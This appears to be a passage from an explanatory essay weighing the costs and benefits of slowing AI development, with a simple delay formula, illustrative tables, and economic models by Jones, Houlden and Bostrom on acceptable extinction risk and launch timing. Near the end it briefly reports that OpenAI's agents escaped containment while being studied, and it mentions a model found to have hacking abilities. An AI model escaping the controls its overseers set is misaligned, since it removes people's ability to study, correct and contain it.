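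Resilience is worth paying for whether or not companies slow down. Unlike a capability limit, it doesn't require anyone to measure what frontier models can do, and it also helps against open-weight models. But defences take time to build, and a slower pace would have given British organisations longer to prepare for the hacking abilities that AISI found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Slow adoption also gives less protection against a model that causes harm inside the company developing it, before any customer uses it. The main disagreement is over the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that society can learn from failures and recover, whereas Amodei fears a failure so large that recovery would be impossible or extremely difficult.

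### When does a delay pay?

Let *r* be the chance of losing everything if there is no delay, *r*′ the chance if there is one, and *c* the share of AI's value that people forgo by waiting. Delay gives the better result on average if

(1 − *r*′) × (1 − *c*) > 1 − *r*,

which simplifies to

*r* − *r*′ > *c* × (1 − *r*′).

If a year's delay forgoes 1% of the value at stake, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If the risk starts at 10%, the delay would have to bring it below about 9.1%. The required reduction is slightly under a full point because the forgone benefits might never have arrived anyway. If the risk starts below 1%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely.

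The calculation is simple, but the two sides would put very different numbers into it. The table uses invented figures to show how much the result depends on those numbers.

| Input | A supporter of delay might say | An opponent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a delay | 10% | 0.5% |
| How much of that risk a year removes | Half | A twentieth |
| Reduction in risk | 5 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |
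| Value forgone by waiting a year | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The last row depends largely on whose benefits people count. If AI's benefits would come evenly over 100 years, losing one year would mean losing 1% of them. The loss would be 2.5% over 40 years and 0.1% over 1,000 years.

A delay can raise the risk if rivals don't join it. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk by 3 points if everyone took part, but there is a 50% chance that an outsider carries on and builds the dangerous system first. If the outsider is careless enough to raise the risk by 4 points, the delay raises the overall risk by half a point (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3), so it isn't worthwhile even if waiting has no other downside.

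Supporters of a long pause dispute the second row in another way. They may think waiting one year would only slightly reduce a very high risk, and conclude that the world should wait many years rather than go ahead.

### What economists' models say about the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance that everyone dies. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. The risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption (6 × 1%), less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2% a year, the cost is 12%, and people should not use AI at all.

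As people get richer they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop using AI. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. In Jones's model, with a 1% annual risk of extinction and γ = 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times as rich but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would be 4%.

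Jones also considers a single risk that people take once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI only raises growth to 10% | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, the prospect of longer lives greatly affects how much risk is acceptable because extra years, unlike extra money, don't quickly lose value. Much of the dispute about acceptable risk therefore depends on whether AI would mainly make people richer or also extend their lives.

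These limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. A 4% risk is below the 4.9% limit, but waiting a year would still be better if it cut the risk to 2% and gave up only 1% of the value. Jones says that delaying until the risk falls may be the best choice, but he leaves that option out of the model. Tom Houlden added it in an extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He corrected an error in his calculations in 2025 and found that a pause was best under some assumptions.

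If a delay mainly costs money, even a small reduction in risk can justify it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to an American, more than a year's output per person. By that standard, a delay that cost 5% of one year's output would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by about 0.05 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

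### Should a pause come now or later?

Bostrom measures the trade-off in years of life instead of money, and counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. On those numbers, launching it immediately would raise their average lifespan unless the chance that it kills everyone were above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, that threshold would fall to 33%.

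Few people would choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The basic version of his model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these answers:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
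| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, or one person in 40, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose a year's wait would cut the risk from 20% to 18%. At the model's death rate, that reduction would not quite justify the wait, but at the actual rate, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points would be enough. So even on Bostrom's assumptions about whose lives count, there is a reasonable case for a delay of about a year if the risk is that high and safety research reduces it that much.

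Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have the dangerous system to study, so he would often move quickly until then and pause before using it widely. Companies would save most of their delay for that point, when competition might make it hardest to hold back. His plan also depends on containing the system while people study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during this kind of work. Amodei thinks today's models can already teach researchers a great deal. If he's right, a slowdown now would be useful.

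Counting future generations would favour a much longer delay, because a year is a tiny part of humanity's possible future and extinction would end all of it. Bostrom leaves future generations out on purpose and says that finding the best timing overall would require weighing other factors.

The best launch date differs even among people alive today. In Bostrom's model, someone who is old or seriously ill gains from an early launch, while a healthy young person has time to wait for a safer one. Jones finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. If that applies to the people who run AI companies, they could choose a pace that is too fast for everyone else even if they judged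 the danger correctly.
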